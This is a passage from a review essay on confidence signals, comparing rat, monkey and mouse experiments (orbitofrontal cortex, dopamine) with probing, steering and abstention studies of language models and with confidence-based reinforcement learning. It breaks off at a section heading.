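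Probes can also transfer within mathematics. In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), probes trained on grade-school problems and tested on olympiad problems, or the reverse, lost little of their ability to identify which problems the model should abandon. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), error detectors trained on standalone arithmetic were still right about 85 percent of the time on arithmetic within step-by-step reasoning.

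One possible explanation for these results is that transfer depends less on the subject than on how the model reaches its answer. Simple arithmetic may resemble recalling a fact, whereas counting facts requires an extra operation even though the subject is the same. The biology questions don't fit this explanation well, since many of them presumably also require recall. Nobody has yet varied subject and procedure independently.

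### A probe trained on ordinary text

A more ambitious test uses a probe that has never seen a question-answering task. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, trained probes on Wikipedia text to predict where a model's next-token predictions would be worse than its output confidence implied. Carmichael then applied them unchanged to three models' answers about short passages, medicine and common misconceptions. The probe and a monitor based on output confidence each flagged a fifth of the answers. In seven of nine combinations of model and task, errors that only the probe flagged made up 10.9 to 13.4 percent of all errors.

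Choosing answers at random might have done as well. A random fifth of the answers will contain, on average, a fifth of the errors that the confidence monitor misses, so if the monitor catches 35 percent of all errors, the random choice will catch another 13 percent of all errors. Carmichael reports this chance level for ordinary text but did not calculate it for question answering. On misconceptions that the models stated confidently, the probe's AUROC was only 0.50 to 0.57. The probes did better on other text, keeping 45 to 75 percent of their Wikipedia signal on general web pages. The signal therefore carries over to predicting other text, but there is little evidence that it carries over to judging whether answers are correct.

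### Shared directions and sums of separate ones

Partial transfer is what we would expect if two tasks use overlapping directions in a model's activations. Suppose that right and wrong answers differ along one direction in each task, and that the noise is equal in all directions. If c is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, and A is the AUROC of a probe trained on the new task, then a probe from the old task will score

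AUROC after transfer = Φ(c × Φ⁻¹(A))

where Φ is again the share of the bell curve below a given value and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. If A is 0.80, the transferred probe scores 0.66 when c is 0.5, 0.57 when c is 0.2 and 0.50 when the directions are at right angles.

Azizian and colleagues describe most of their pairs of probes as nearly orthogonal (almost at right angles) because the cosines were below 0.5. This is a loose use of the term that favors their thesis, since a cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in the model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Ordinary cosines are also a poor guide when noise is larger in some directions than in others, as it usually is in real networks. Ordinary cosines explained only 35 percent of the variation in transfer in this study, while a version that corrects for unequal noise explained at least 95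 percent in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026).

That paper argues that general and task-specific directions both exist, so studies that find broad transfer and studies that find almost none can both be right. But steering the model along the specific directions changed its behavior more effectively than steering it along the general ones. One explanation the paper offers is that a general direction may be a sum of specific ones, and that a probe can use this sum even though the model doesn't.

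Such a sum could mislead, because one readout can serve many tasks without any signal common to them if it has been fitted to all of them. Azizian and colleagues found that a single probe trained on all seven sets of questions did nearly as well as seven separate probes, but adding together the weights of the separate probes worked about as well as the single probe. When they trained a probe on six sets and tested it on the seventh, its performance dropped substantially. The same could be true of a rat trained on both odors and sounds, so tests with new stimuli or untrained tasks are more informative.

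### Transfer without self-monitoring

Even excellent transfer wouldn't show that a model monitors itself. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a separately trained model that estimates whether other models' answers are correct. Leaving some benchmarks out of its training lowered its average AUROC on them by only 0.002. Evidently, a model that judges other models' answers can learn something very general about what wrong answers look like.

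A first-order signal can transfer too. The answer-logit difference uses the same formula for every two-option question and needs no fitting, and it helped predict accuracy on questions about both pictures and city populations. Across 14 models, Carmichael found that controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60 percent of the raw probe signal. A probe that transfers may therefore be measuring output confidence, which the model computes in every task.

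Transfer helps rule out narrow cues, but it can't establish that a signal is second-order. It would be unfair to require a probe trained on trivia to work on word problems before counting a model's signal as similar to an animal's. The rats' two tasks used different senses but had the same kind of choice and reward, so they are more like trivia and city questions than like trivia and algebra. Monkeys' betting carries over from perception to memory, but it isn't known whether a neural readout does too.

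### What a matched test would require

Finding the same effect separately in two datasets does not show that a confidence readout transfers between them. One probe might reach an AUROC of 0.80 on trivia by detecting obscure names, and another might reach 0.80 on mathematics by detecting long calculations. The effect would replicate even though the probes detect different things. Kumaran's findings about verbal confidence on two sets of questions are likewise evidence that a pattern recurs, not that one readout works for both.

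In a matched test, the researchers would choose two tasks with the same answer format and adjust the questions until the model was equally accurate on both. They would use one task to train the probe and choose its layer and any threshold, then apply the probe unchanged to the other task. They would repeat the test with the tasks swapped, and compare each result with that of a probe trained on the new task using the same number of examples.

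Researchers would also have to remove question difficulty as a cue. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) does this within a single task. The model attempts each problem several times, and the probe has to score the successful attempts above the failed attempts at the same problem. If a probe trained on trivia could do this for mathematics, it would have to be detecting something about the answer. Researchers should also check that the probe outperforms both output confidence and a separate judge given only the text.

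To run the equivalent test in monkeys, researchers would teach them to bet only on perceptual decisions, record the same neurons during perception and memory tasks, and fit a decoder to the perceptual trials. They would then test whether the decoder could tell right from wrong memory choices of equal difficulty, using trials recorded before the monkeys had learned anything from betting on memory. If the decoder failed but the monkeys' first bets on memory were accurate, the betting would have carried over, and the shared signal would have to be elsewhere in the brain or in a form the decoder couldn't read. None of the monkey experiments on perception and memory described above recorded neurons.

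## How confidence controls waiting, opting out and abstaining

A decoder that works on a new task shows that an experimenter who can read the neurons or activations could estimate whether a choice is right, but the animal or model may never use that information.

Some signals in language models may go unused in this way. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into thousands of separate features, to find features that were more active when a model was confidently wrong than when it was confidently right. They then switched off 137 of these features in Llama 3.1 8B, one at a time, and accuracy changed by an average of only 0.03 percent. These features could help an experimenter spot errors. The small change in accuracy doesn't prove that the model ignores them, because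 other features may carry the same information, or the model may use these features for something other than choosing an answer.

A correlation between a signal and behavior doesn't show that the signal influences the behavior either, because difficulty could drive both, as it could with the monkeys' neural firing and bets. Statistical controls remove only the causes that the experimenter measured. An intervention changes the signal while the question stays the same, so if behavior changes, something that the intervention altered must influence it. The experimenter still has to work out what that was, because drugs, electric currents and steering vectors rarely change only one thing.

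### How long a rat should wait

Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, trained ten rats to sort mixtures of two odors and then wait for water. After a correct choice, the water came after 0.5 to 8 seconds, with short delays the most common. After an error, the rat got no water and no signal that it had chosen wrongly, so it waited until it gave up. As in the monkeys' waiting task, the experimenters also withheld the water on some correct trials, here 10 to 15 percent.

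The delays roughly followed an exponential distribution, which means that if water is coming, it is equally likely to arrive at any moment. Its time constant, τ, was 1.5 seconds. Suppose the rat begins its wait with confidence C. Each second without water makes it more likely that the choice was wrong, and after t seconds the chance that it was right has fallen to

P(correct | no water by t) = C e^(−t/τ) / (1 − C + C e^(−t/τ))

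If the choice was right, water arrives at a rate of 1/τ per second, so the rat can expect reward at a rate equal to this probability divided by τ. If it leaves, it can start a new trial and earn rewards at its average rate for the session, k per second. It should therefore leave when the probability has dropped to kτ. Solving for t gives

optimal waiting time = τ ln [ C / (1 − C) × (1 − kτ) / (kτ) ]

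If a rat can earn one reward every 7.5 seconds by moving on, kτ is 0.2, and the rat should give up once the chance that it was right has fallen to 20 percent. A rat that starts out 60 percent confident reaches that point after 2.7 seconds, and one that starts out 90 percent confident reaches it after 5.4 seconds.

The logarithm turns the product into a sum, so one part of the waiting time depends on confidence and the other on the value of leaving. If rewards elsewhere become twice as frequent, the two waits shrink to 1.2 and 3.9 seconds, but the gap between them stays at 2.7 seconds. A rat that becomes impatient should therefore shorten all its waits by the same amount. If it instead loses access to its confidence, it should wait about equally long whether it was right or wrong.

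Lak and colleagues estimated the noise in each rat's perception from its choices, then fitted the waiting times by adjusting only k, with a standard allowance for imprecise timing. The model matched the rats' behavior well. On mixtures of intermediate difficulty, all ten rats were more accurate on trials with long waits than on trials with short ones. Their waits also followed the folded-X pattern. In seven of the ten rats, the outcome of the previous trial also affected the wait.

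### Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex

To test whether waiting depends on the orbitofrontal cortex, Lak and colleagues implanted thin tubes in nine rats and injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons. The tubes were correctly placed in only four rats, so the main result comes from those four, though they completed 11,106 trials under the drug and 24,032 without it.

The drug did not affect how accurately the rats chose, how long they sniffed or how quickly they moved. Their average wait didn't change significantly, except in one rat. But on the drug they waited less after correct choices and longer after errors. Accuracy was hardly better on trials with long waits than on trials with short ones, and all four rats showed this weaker link between waiting time and accuracy.

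Impatience can't explain this, because it would have shortened the waits after errors too. A broken sense of time is also unlikely, since the average wait stayed about the same. The misplaced tubes provided a check. In two rats they reached the piriform cortex, which processes smells, and the drug made those rats' choices worse. In three others the tubes missed the orbitofrontal region, and the drug affected neither choices nor waits.

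The experiment shows that rats need the orbitofrontal cortex to match their waiting time to their chance of being right. It doesn't show that this area calculates that chance. Lak and colleagues think it more likely that other areas compute choice and confidence together and relay the confidence to the orbitofrontal cortex.

### Moving the evidence moves the bet

When experimenters intervene on the evidence instead, choices and confidence change together. *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision* (Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues, 2014) reports stimulating two areas of visual cortex, MT and MST, in two monkeys doing the sure-bet task with moving dots. Neurons in these areas respond to motion in a preferred direction, and neighboring neurons tend to prefer the same one, so a weak current at a well-chosen site should act as extra evidence for that direction.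 The experimenters applied the current on half the trials, at 63 sites. They rewarded the monkeys according to the dots' actual motion, so a monkey misled by the current earned nothing.

If the neurons at a site preferred rightward motion, the current made the monkey choose right more often. Its bets also changed as if it had seen more rightward motion. It took the sure bet less often when the dots moved right, because the current and the dots favored the same choice, and more often when they moved left. The monkey might instead have noticed that something was odd and taken the sure bet more often on all stimulated trials, or its confidence might have kept following the real dots while its choices followed the current. Across the sites, the shift in choices and the shift in sure bets had a correlation of 0.87. On average, the current's effect was like adding about 11 percentage points to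 the motion strength.

Fetsch and colleagues also fitted an accumulation model to the trials without current, then estimated the current's effect only from how often the monkeys took the sure bet. The model correctly predicted which direction the monkeys would choose on stimulated trials, using the same criterion for opting out and the same mapping from accumulated evidence to confidence.

The monkeys could report a real loss of confidence. At eight sites, the experimenters used a current about ten times stronger, which probably activated neurons with many different preferences. Accuracy fell, and sure bets rose from 45 to 49 percent. In another control, they replaced the current with extra motion on the screen, and choices and bets again shifted together.

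This is strong evidence that choice and confidence use the same sensory signals, but weaker evidence that they share one decision variable. The current entered near the start of the process, so it would affect every later stage. In Fleming and Daw's model, a separate evaluator has its own noisy evidence, and the current could have pushed that evidence and the decision variable in the same direction. If the monkeys had such an evaluator, it had no other information good enough to reveal that the motion was false.

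The rat and monkey results are compatible, because choice and confidence could draw on the same evidence but later guide action through separate pathways. An early change would then affect both, while damage to one of the later pathways would affect only one. No experiment has shown both effects in the same animals.

### Where the threshold belongs

A confidence signal can't control opting out without a rule for how much confidence is enough. Suppose that a right answer earns R, a wrong one costs L and opting out earns S. Answering pays better on average when confidence is above

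threshold = (S + L) / (R + L)

In the stimulation experiment, the sure bet was worth between 64 and 82 percent of the full reward. If errors carried no penalty, the monkeys should gamble only when their chance of being right was above a threshold in the same range. The timeout of five to six seconds after each error should raise that threshold. Their fitted threshold was 65 percent, so they gambled a little more than the rewards justified, but the threshold was still reasonable.

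A language model's threshold for abstaining has to come from its training and the wording of the prompt. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran and colleagues estimated this threshold for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. In the first phase, the models answered 1,000 four-option questions. In the second, they went through the same questions with a fifth option to abstain. In the third, the researchers steered Gemma's activations on 500 of the questions. In the fourth and last, they told all four models to abstain when their confidence was below a stated level.

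The threshold estimated from the second phase is the confidence at which a model abstains half the time. The last column of the table, from the fourth phase, gives the stated level at which a model with 80 percent confidence would abstain half the time. This level would be 80 if the model followed the instruction exactly.

| Model | Accuracy with no option to abstain | Abstained when allowed | Accuracy when it answered | Fitted threshold | Stated level at which 80% confidence leads to abstaining half the time |
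|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55% | 27% | 57% | 38% | 54% |
| Qwen 80B | 66% | 44% | 71% | 68% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | 57% | 69% | 77% | 46% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 68% | 82% | 77% | 74% | 76% |

The accuracies in the fourth column are calculated from the study's counts of right and wrong answers, although its text gives slightly higher figures for Gemma (60.5 percent) and Qwen (73.1 percent). GPT-4o's threshold of 77 percent is uncertain, because the study's regression on confidence alone gives an estimate of about 56 percent.

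If abstaining scores zero and a right answer earns one point, a threshold of 77 percent is correct when a wrong answer loses about 3.3 points. Gemma's threshold implies a penalty of only 0.6 points. All four models received the same warning that it was better to be safe than sorry, so they seem to have weighted mistakes very differently.

Confidence from the first phase predicted abstention in all four models. In GPT-4o, its standardized effect was about ten times that of question difficulty, question topic or how easily Wikipedia searches found relevant text. Confidence still left most of the variation in abstention unexplained, with a fit of 0.106 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Abstaining improved accuracy only modestly. For example, DeepSeek abstained on 82 percent of the questions, and its accuracy rose by nine points.

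The models also acted on information that was not very good at revealing errors. Verbal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance (AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.60), yet it helped predict abstention even after the analysis included confidence from token probabilities. In Gemma, a probe trained to read correctness from the activations just before the answer did not improve predictions of abstention beyond those two confidence measures. Other information in the same activations did predict abstention, but Kumaran and colleagues don't know what it is.

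Llama 3.1 70B was also tested but left out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4 percent of questions. This was reasonable, since a threshold fitted to about 40 abstentions would have been unreliable. But the exclusion weakens the paper's suggestion that different language models converge on using confidence to guide abstention. Llama may have had a usable confidence signal that seldom affected its decisions, or its confidence threshold for abstaining may have been very low. We can't tell how common either case is by analyzing only models that often abstain.

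### What the steering vector contains

Steering greatly changed how often Gemma abstained. Without it, the model abstained on about 28 percent of the questions. At the highest strength, averaged over layers 30 to 40, the high-confidence vector cut this to 7.0 percent and the low-confidence vector raised it to 66.5 percent. Because adding and subtracting the same vector had opposite effects, general damage to the network probably doesn't explain the results. Random vectors are another useful control. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering along a learned correctness direction changed the model's output by 9.1 percentage points, while random and perpendicular directions changed it by less than one point.

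It is less clear that Gemma's vector represents confidence. Kumaran and colleagues built it from trials that already included the option to abstain, ranked by the model's confidence in its best answer minus its confidence in abstaining. The averages were 0.64 for the answer and 0.12 for abstaining in the high-confidence group, and 0.29 and 0.27 in the low-confidence group. The vector therefore contrasts trials on which the model was far from abstaining with trials on which it nearly abstained. Adding the vector might increase the model's confidence in its answer, but it might also just reduce the model's preference for the fifth option, which is to abstain.

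Kumaran and colleagues chose these trials because steering vectors usually work best in the setting they come from. But in doing so they gave up the main advantage of their first phase, in which they measured confidence before abstaining was possible.

The mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a measured intermediate step, doesn't solve the problem. It attributed 67 percent of the effect of steering to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and another 26 percent to a change in policy, meaning how readily the model abstains at a given level of confidence in its best answer. But the measure of confidence includes the probability of the fifth option, and Gemma picks the most probable option. It abstains when the fifth option is more probable than the best real answer, so the intermediate step is almost the same thing as the outcome.

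Kumaran and colleagues accept a similar argument elsewhere in the study. When they analyze the stated thresholds, they exclude probabilities recorded with abstaining as an option, because these already reflect the decision to abstain. A better mediator for the steering phase would use only the four real answers and measure how much the best one stands out from the other three. If steering increased this difference, and the increase predicted the fall in abstention, the case that steering works through confidence would be much stronger.

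The meaning of choosing the fifth option is also somewhat unclear. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) separates doubt about whether a question can be answered from doubt about whether one's own answer is correct, and finds that output confidence is a poor guide to whether a question can be answered. A model that took the warning literally might have been judging whether any of the options was correct, instead of judging its own reliability.

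A model can also choose an extra option regardless of what it says. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), replacing the option "Unknown" with irrelevant words such as "Triangular" changed abstention rates by at most 6.2 percentage points. A model that is unsure which of four answers is right gives each a low probability, so it can more easily choose even a meaningless fifth option. Low confidence would then predict choosing that option even if the model did not treat it as a way to abstain. Repeating the experiment with a meaningless fifth option would show how much of the relationship comes from this effect.

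Later work by Kumaran answers several of these objections. Gemma 4 31B first answered each question and rated its confidence, with no mention of abstaining. It was then given its answer again and decided whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know". Kumaran extracted a direction related to verbal confidence from the model's state just after the answer, and steering along it changed the later decision. No option to abstain existed when that state formed, so the direction can't encode the appeal of a particular option. The answer was also already fixed, so steering couldn't have affected the decision by changing the answer.

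This makes it considerably more likely that a state formed before the offer influences abstention. It is still unclear whether that state counts as confidence, because in the same model, Gemma, it predicted whether the model would stand by an answer far better than whether the answer was right. Kumaran calls it commit-readiness. The models' abstentions did track errors to some extent. Four models that reason before answering abstained 5 to 26 percentage points more often after wrong answers than after right ones, in all 16 combinations of model and question set.

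A better choice of trials could also improve the vector. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) builds its steering vector from differences in stated confidence within the same question, so that topic and difficulty can't affect it. Building the vector this way, before any mention of abstaining, would remove most of the alternative explanations for Gemma's behavior, but the vector might still encode a willingness to sound sure.

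### Impairing confidence but not answers

Steering Gemma did not reproduce the rat result. After the drug, a rat's waiting time no longer tracked its accuracy, but its average wait stayed about the same. Steering raised or lowered Gemma's overall abstention rate, which is closer to how a rat's waits would shift if the value of leaving changed. Steering seems to have left Gemma's ability to answer intact. With the strongest high-confidence steering, Gemma answered 93 percent of the questions and got 53.7 percent of those right, close to its 55 percent accuracy when it could not abstain.

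To match the rat result, an intervention would have to stop a model from abstaining mainly on questions it would get wrong. The model would still have to abstain about as often as before and be just as accurate when it must answer. The intervention would also have to be active while the model answered, as the drug was while the rats chose, because otherwise we would expect accuracy to stay the same.

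This last condition excludes an experiment that otherwise comes close. In a study of verbal confidence, Kumaran and colleagues disrupted Gemma's ratings by replacing its post-answer activation with an average, but the answer was already in the prompt, so the intervention could not make the answer worse. They also measured how much the ratings changed, not whether they became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

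*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes removing three "confidence neurons" from GPT-2 Medium, a small model from 2019, while it produced its output. This lowered the entropy of its predictions by more than 3 percent. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so the model became slightly more certain. Its prediction error changed by only 0.1 percent, so these neurons adjust confidence almost without affecting which tokens the model favors. However, GPT-2 was predicting ordinary text and had no option to abstain. The change also looks more like a shift in overall certainty than a loss of the ability to distinguish predictions that are likely to be right from those that aren't.

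Patel and colleagues produced a much larger change in a model answering questions. Their first results differed from the rat finding, because switching off features associated with uncertainty often harmed accuracy, in the worst case by about 10 percent for a single feature. But they also selected 55 features that were more active both when Llama 3.1 8B was unsure and when it was wrong, and that had reduced uncertainty without lowering accuracy when switched off. On questions not used for the selection, switching off all 55 reduced the entropy of the answers from 0.82 to 0.21, while accuracy rose slightly, from 61.9 to 63.0 percent. Switching off random features had almost no effect.

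Switching off the 55 features shows that experimenters can change a language model's confidence greatly without making its answers worse. The model became more certain overall, but it may still have been surer of its right answers than of its wrong ones. Comparing the AUROC of its confidence before and after the intervention would show whether its confidence had become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones or had only risen. If the AUROC fell, the next step would be to let the model abstain and see whether it still withheld mostly wrong answers.

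## How confidence enters learning and dopamine signals

Besides controlling waiting and opting out within a trial, confidence can affect how much an animal learns from the outcome. An animal can learn more from a reward after a near-guess than from one after an easy choice, because it was less sure the reward would come.

Reward prediction error is the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. Neuroscientists link it to dopamine, a chemical messenger released by neurons in the midbrain. *Dopamine, Prediction Error and Beyond* describes the classic observations, which Schultz and colleagues published in 1997. Dopamine neurons in macaques fired more when juice arrived unexpectedly. When a visual cue predicted the juice, they fired at the cue instead of the juice, and they fired less than usual if the predicted juice didn't come.

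### The size of a surprise

Suppose that a correct choice earns a reward of size R and an error earns nothing. A choice made with confidence C is then worth C × R on average. If r is the reward that actually arrives, the prediction error is

δ = r − C × R

With R set to 1, the errors for an unsure and a confident choice are:

| Confidence | Prediction error after a reward | Prediction error after no reward |
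|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | +0.45 | −0.55 |
| 0.95 | +0.05 | −0.95 |

A reward produces a prediction error nine times as large after the low-confidence choice. If confidence is well calibrated, the positive and negative errors cancel out over many trials. An animal that was 95 percent confident but right only 80 percent of the time would have an average error of −0.15, so it could in principle learn from its outcomes to be less overconfident.

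An animal without a confidence signal would still have prediction errors. If it expected its average reward and was right on 75 percent of trials, every reward would produce an error of +0.25. If it had instead learned the average reward for each stimulus, rewards after hard stimuli would produce larger errors. Larger dopamine responses to rewards on hard trials therefore don't by themselves show that confidence is involved. A better test, as with the rat orbitofrontal neurons, is whether dopamine activity before the outcome differs between right and wrong choices about the same stimulus.

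### Dopamine neurons in monkeys judging motion

Lak, Nomoto and colleagues (2017), in *Midbrain Dopamine Neurons Signal Belief in Choice Accuracy during a Perceptual Decision*, examined dopamine neurons in monkeys that judged moving dots. According to *Dopaminergic computations for perceptual decisions* (Liebana, Fritsche and Lak, 2024), stronger motion made the neurons fire more while the monkey watched the dots and less when the reward came. The formula predicts both effects, but learned averages for each stimulus would also predict them.

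The firing before feedback also predicted trial-to-trial fluctuations in accuracy that the average reward for the stimulus could not explain, so a model that stores only that average doesn't fit. Lak and colleagues accounted for the firing with a learning model that uses a noisy impression of the dots to estimate the probability that the choice is correct.

The confidence-dependent responses began before the monkeys started reporting their choice. Strictly defined, confidence follows a choice. But a monkey may settle on an answer before it moves, so the timing doesn't show whether the signal was a forecast made before the choice or a judgment made after it.

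### Mouse prefrontal cortex and dopamine

The causal evidence comes from mice. In *Dopaminergic and Prefrontal Basis of Learning from Sensory Confidence and Reward Value* (Lak, Okun and colleagues, 2020), mice turned a wheel to report whether a striped patch appeared on their left or right. The patch's contrast varied at random. Correct choices earned 2.4 microliters of water on one side and 1.2 on the other, and the larger reward switched sides without warning every 50 to 350 trials.

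In the model fitted to the mice's choices, p_L and p_R are the probabilities that the patch is on the left or right, given a noisy impression of it, and V_L and V_R are the learned values of choosing each side. The mouse chooses the side with the larger product, p × V. That product is the predicted value of the choice, and after the outcome the value of the chosen side changes by a fraction α of the prediction error:

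V ← V + α(r − p × V)

Suppose both values are 1, a reward is 1, and α is 0.2. A rewarded left choice made with 55 percent confidence raises V_L to 1.09, so the mouse will then choose left whenever left has more than about a 48 percent chance of being correct. At 95 percent confidence, V_L would rise only to 1.01, and the bias would be negligible. Neither change could alter the choice on a clear patch.

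The mice behaved this way. They were more likely to choose the same side on the next trial after a correct choice about a faint patch, but not after a correct choice about a clear one. This slightly hurt their performance because the patches appeared in random order. A mouse that fully understood the task would only have needed to track which side currently gave the larger reward.

The researchers recorded 1,566 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex, of which 316 responded to task events. Average activity around the time of the movement was higher when the pending reward was larger and, on correct trials, when the contrast was higher. Activity was lower on errors, where contrast made no significant difference. Dopamine neurons tracked the predicted value before the outcome and the prediction error after it.

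Lak and colleagues then used light to control each group of neurons at different moments:

| Neurons | Change | Before the outcome | At the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medial prefrontal cortex | Suppressed | Current choices unchanged; stronger learning from reward size | No effect |
| Midbrain dopamine neurons | Activated | No effect on choices or learning | Later choices shifted toward the paired side |
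| Midbrain dopamine neurons | Suppressed | Not reported | Later choices shifted away from the paired side |

The formula can explain the prefrontal result, which looks odd on its own. If suppression lowers the predicted value, the same reward becomes more surprising and the mouse learns more from it. The model reproduced the effect by subtracting a constant from the predicted value.

That constant limits what the experiment shows about confidence. If it is 0.2, the prediction error after a reward would rise from 0.45 to 0.65 at low confidence and from 0.05 to 0.25 at high confidence, so the difference would stay at 0.40. Suppression thus changed how much reward the mouse expected overall, but not how strongly that expectation depended on confidence. An intervention specific to confidence would make the mouse learn equally from easy and hard successes, much as silencing the orbitofrontal cortex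 in rats made their waiting times after right and wrong choices more similar.

The finding that early dopamine activity has no effect may not hold everywhere either. Liebana and colleagues cite a study in which manipulating dopamine fibers that lead to the posterior striatum, a region deep in the brain, influenced decisions about sounds.

### Hard successes bias the next choice

The bias after hard successes also occurs in other tasks. *Reinforcement biases subsequent perceptual decisions when confidence is low* (Lak, Hueske and colleagues, 2020) reports it in six datasets from four laboratories, covering smell, hearing and vision in rats, mice and people.

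A slow drift in preference could produce the same effect. An animal that favors left for a while will get more of the hard left trials right, and it will also tend to choose left on the next trial, even if it learns nothing from the reward. A reward cannot influence the trial before it, so Lak and colleagues subtracted the bias on the preceding trial from the bias on the following one, and the effect of difficulty remained.

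When sound and odor trials were randomly mixed, success on a hard sound also biased a rat's next choice about an odor, and success on a hard odor biased its next choice about a sound. The rewards seem to have changed the value of going left or right, regardless of what the rat had heard or smelled. Along with the orbitofrontal neurons whose activity predicted later changes of strategy, this is some evidence for a confidence signal that serves both senses.

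Models that learned only average rewards failed to reproduce the pattern, as did a rule of repeating whatever had just earned a reward. A simple classifier that adjusts its boundary after each trial reproduced it. The classifier computed confidence from the distance between the stimulus and the boundary, a first-order quantity like |d|. Learning that depends on confidence therefore doesn't require a separate evaluator.

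Some individuals showed almost no such bias, a few showed the opposite bias, and behavior after errors varied too much to support a general rule. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons* (Tsutsui-Kimura, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2020) found no significant bias in 22 mice. In that task the better-rewarded side stayed the same for the whole session, so the mice may have had less reason to keep adjusting.

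### Confidence or expected reward

The dopamine recordings have the same problem as those from the rat orbitofrontal cortex. When every correct choice earns the same amount, the expected reward is confidence multiplied by a constant, so no analysis of the firing can separate the two.

Varying the reward size helps separate confidence from expected reward, because a pure confidence signal should stay the same while a signal for expected reward should rise with the size. The mouse prefrontal and dopamine signals rose with both contrast and reward size, so they fit expected reward. The monkey dopamine neurons also reflected both the size of the coming reward and confidence in getting it.

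Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues had mice sort odor mixtures for water rewards of different sizes. A correct choice earned a large or medium drop on one side and a medium or small drop on the other, so a medium drop was worse than expected on the first side and better than expected on the second. The researchers could explain all the activity in dopamine fibers as moment-by-moment changes in expected reward, although it first looked like a mixture of value, confidence and feedback.

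Tsutsui-Kimura and colleagues also disagree with the monkey study about timing. Before their mice moved, stronger evidence raised dopamine activity only when the mice were going to choose the better-rewarded side. The pattern expected from confidence appeared for both sides only after the mice had committed to a choice. They argue that the monkey study examined only choices of the better-rewarded side, and that their own data would have given the same result if they had examined only those choices. The two studies used different species and recorded from different parts of the neurons, so the monkeys may still have had an earlier signal, but this objection weakens the evidence for it.

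Dopamine neurons respond to expected reward even when there is no decision to be confident about. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reviews experiments in which these neurons responded similarly to cues with the same expected value, even when the probability and size of the reward differed. A 50% chance of 0.4 milliliters of juice should therefore have the same effect as a guaranteed 0.2 milliliters. The commentary *what dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025) describes newer evidence that dopamine signals depend on an animal's beliefs about what is happening in a task and when. These beliefs may or may not include confidence in a choice.

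Dopamine is therefore better described as a signal about reward that uses confidence than as a confidence signal. As in the rat orbitofrontal cortex, the information about correctness may come from elsewhere in the brain. That information might not be an explicit probability of being correct, because an animal could learn directly how much reward tends to follow each internal reading.

Individual neurons are the best candidates for a purer confidence signal. Liebana and colleagues report that in the monkey motion task, some dopamine neurons tracked uncertainty about the decision and others tracked the size of the reward. To test the neurons that tracked uncertainty, an experimenter could sometimes follow the monkey's choice with a tone that guarantees juice whether or not the choice was right. Expected reward would then be the same for every choice, so a neuron that still distinguished right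 choices from wrong ones would be tracking correctness.

### The success rate in group-based training

A language model's weights are fixed in ordinary use, so it can respond to a surprising outcome only within a conversation. An experimenter could tell a model that "left" was correct for either a hard picture or an easy one, then see which feedback makes it more likely to answer "left" on the next hard picture. None of the language model experiments described so far did this.

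Weights do change during training. In reinforcement learning, a program has the model write answers, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make answers with high scores more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common version, samples several answers to the same question and compares each score with the group's average:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

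Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0. If 11 of 20 answers are right, the average is 0.55, and a right answer is 0.45 above it. If 19 are right, a right answer is only 0.05 above the average. These differences are the same as those in the table of prediction errors. Dividing them by the standard deviation gives 0.90 and 0.23, so a right answer to the harder question still has about four times as much influence.

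The training program calculates the expected success rate by counting right answers, not from any confidence signal in the model. The rate is the same for every answer in the group, right or wrong. It corresponds to the average reward for a stimulus, which the monkey dopamine recordings ruled out as the explanation for the dopamine signal.

### Certainty as the reward

Some newer methods use the model's own confidence as the reward. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Intuitor, which replaces the score for correctness with "self-certainty", a measure of how far the model's probabilities for the possible next tokens are from equal at each step. Intuitor samples a group of answers and strengthens the ones the model produced with the most certainty, so it needs no reference answers.

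After training on mathematics problems, Qwen2.5 3B improved from 67.3 to 79.2 percent on a grade-school test, while GRPO with correct answers reached 82.6 percent. On a programming test, its score rose from 9.3 to 15.3 percent but fell to 8.5 percent with GRPO. Some of the improvement from such training probably comes from more orderly answers. A smaller model that had often produced gibberish went from 0.2 to 71.1 percent on the grade-school test, a gain too large to come mostly from new mathematical ability.

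In the animal models, the brain subtracts confidence from the reward, whereas Intuitor uses confidence as the reward. Training a rat this way would mean giving it water whenever it felt sure. The procedure cannot detect when a confident answer is wrong, and *DE-Venus* (2026) warns that an overconfident model may reinforce its own errors.

In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of failure when they ran Intuitor's training for longer. Accuracy rose and then declined in all three models they tried. In two of them, accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell to zero while self-certainty kept rising.

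Their alternative ranks the tokens in each answer by certainty and compares answers at several points of the ranking. An answer earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the others. Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B trained this way averaged 39.2 percent across 12 tests at the end of training, compared with 34.5 percent for Intuitor at its best checkpoint. The method makes certainty a safer guide but still never compares it with an outcome.

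### Scoring the confidence a model states

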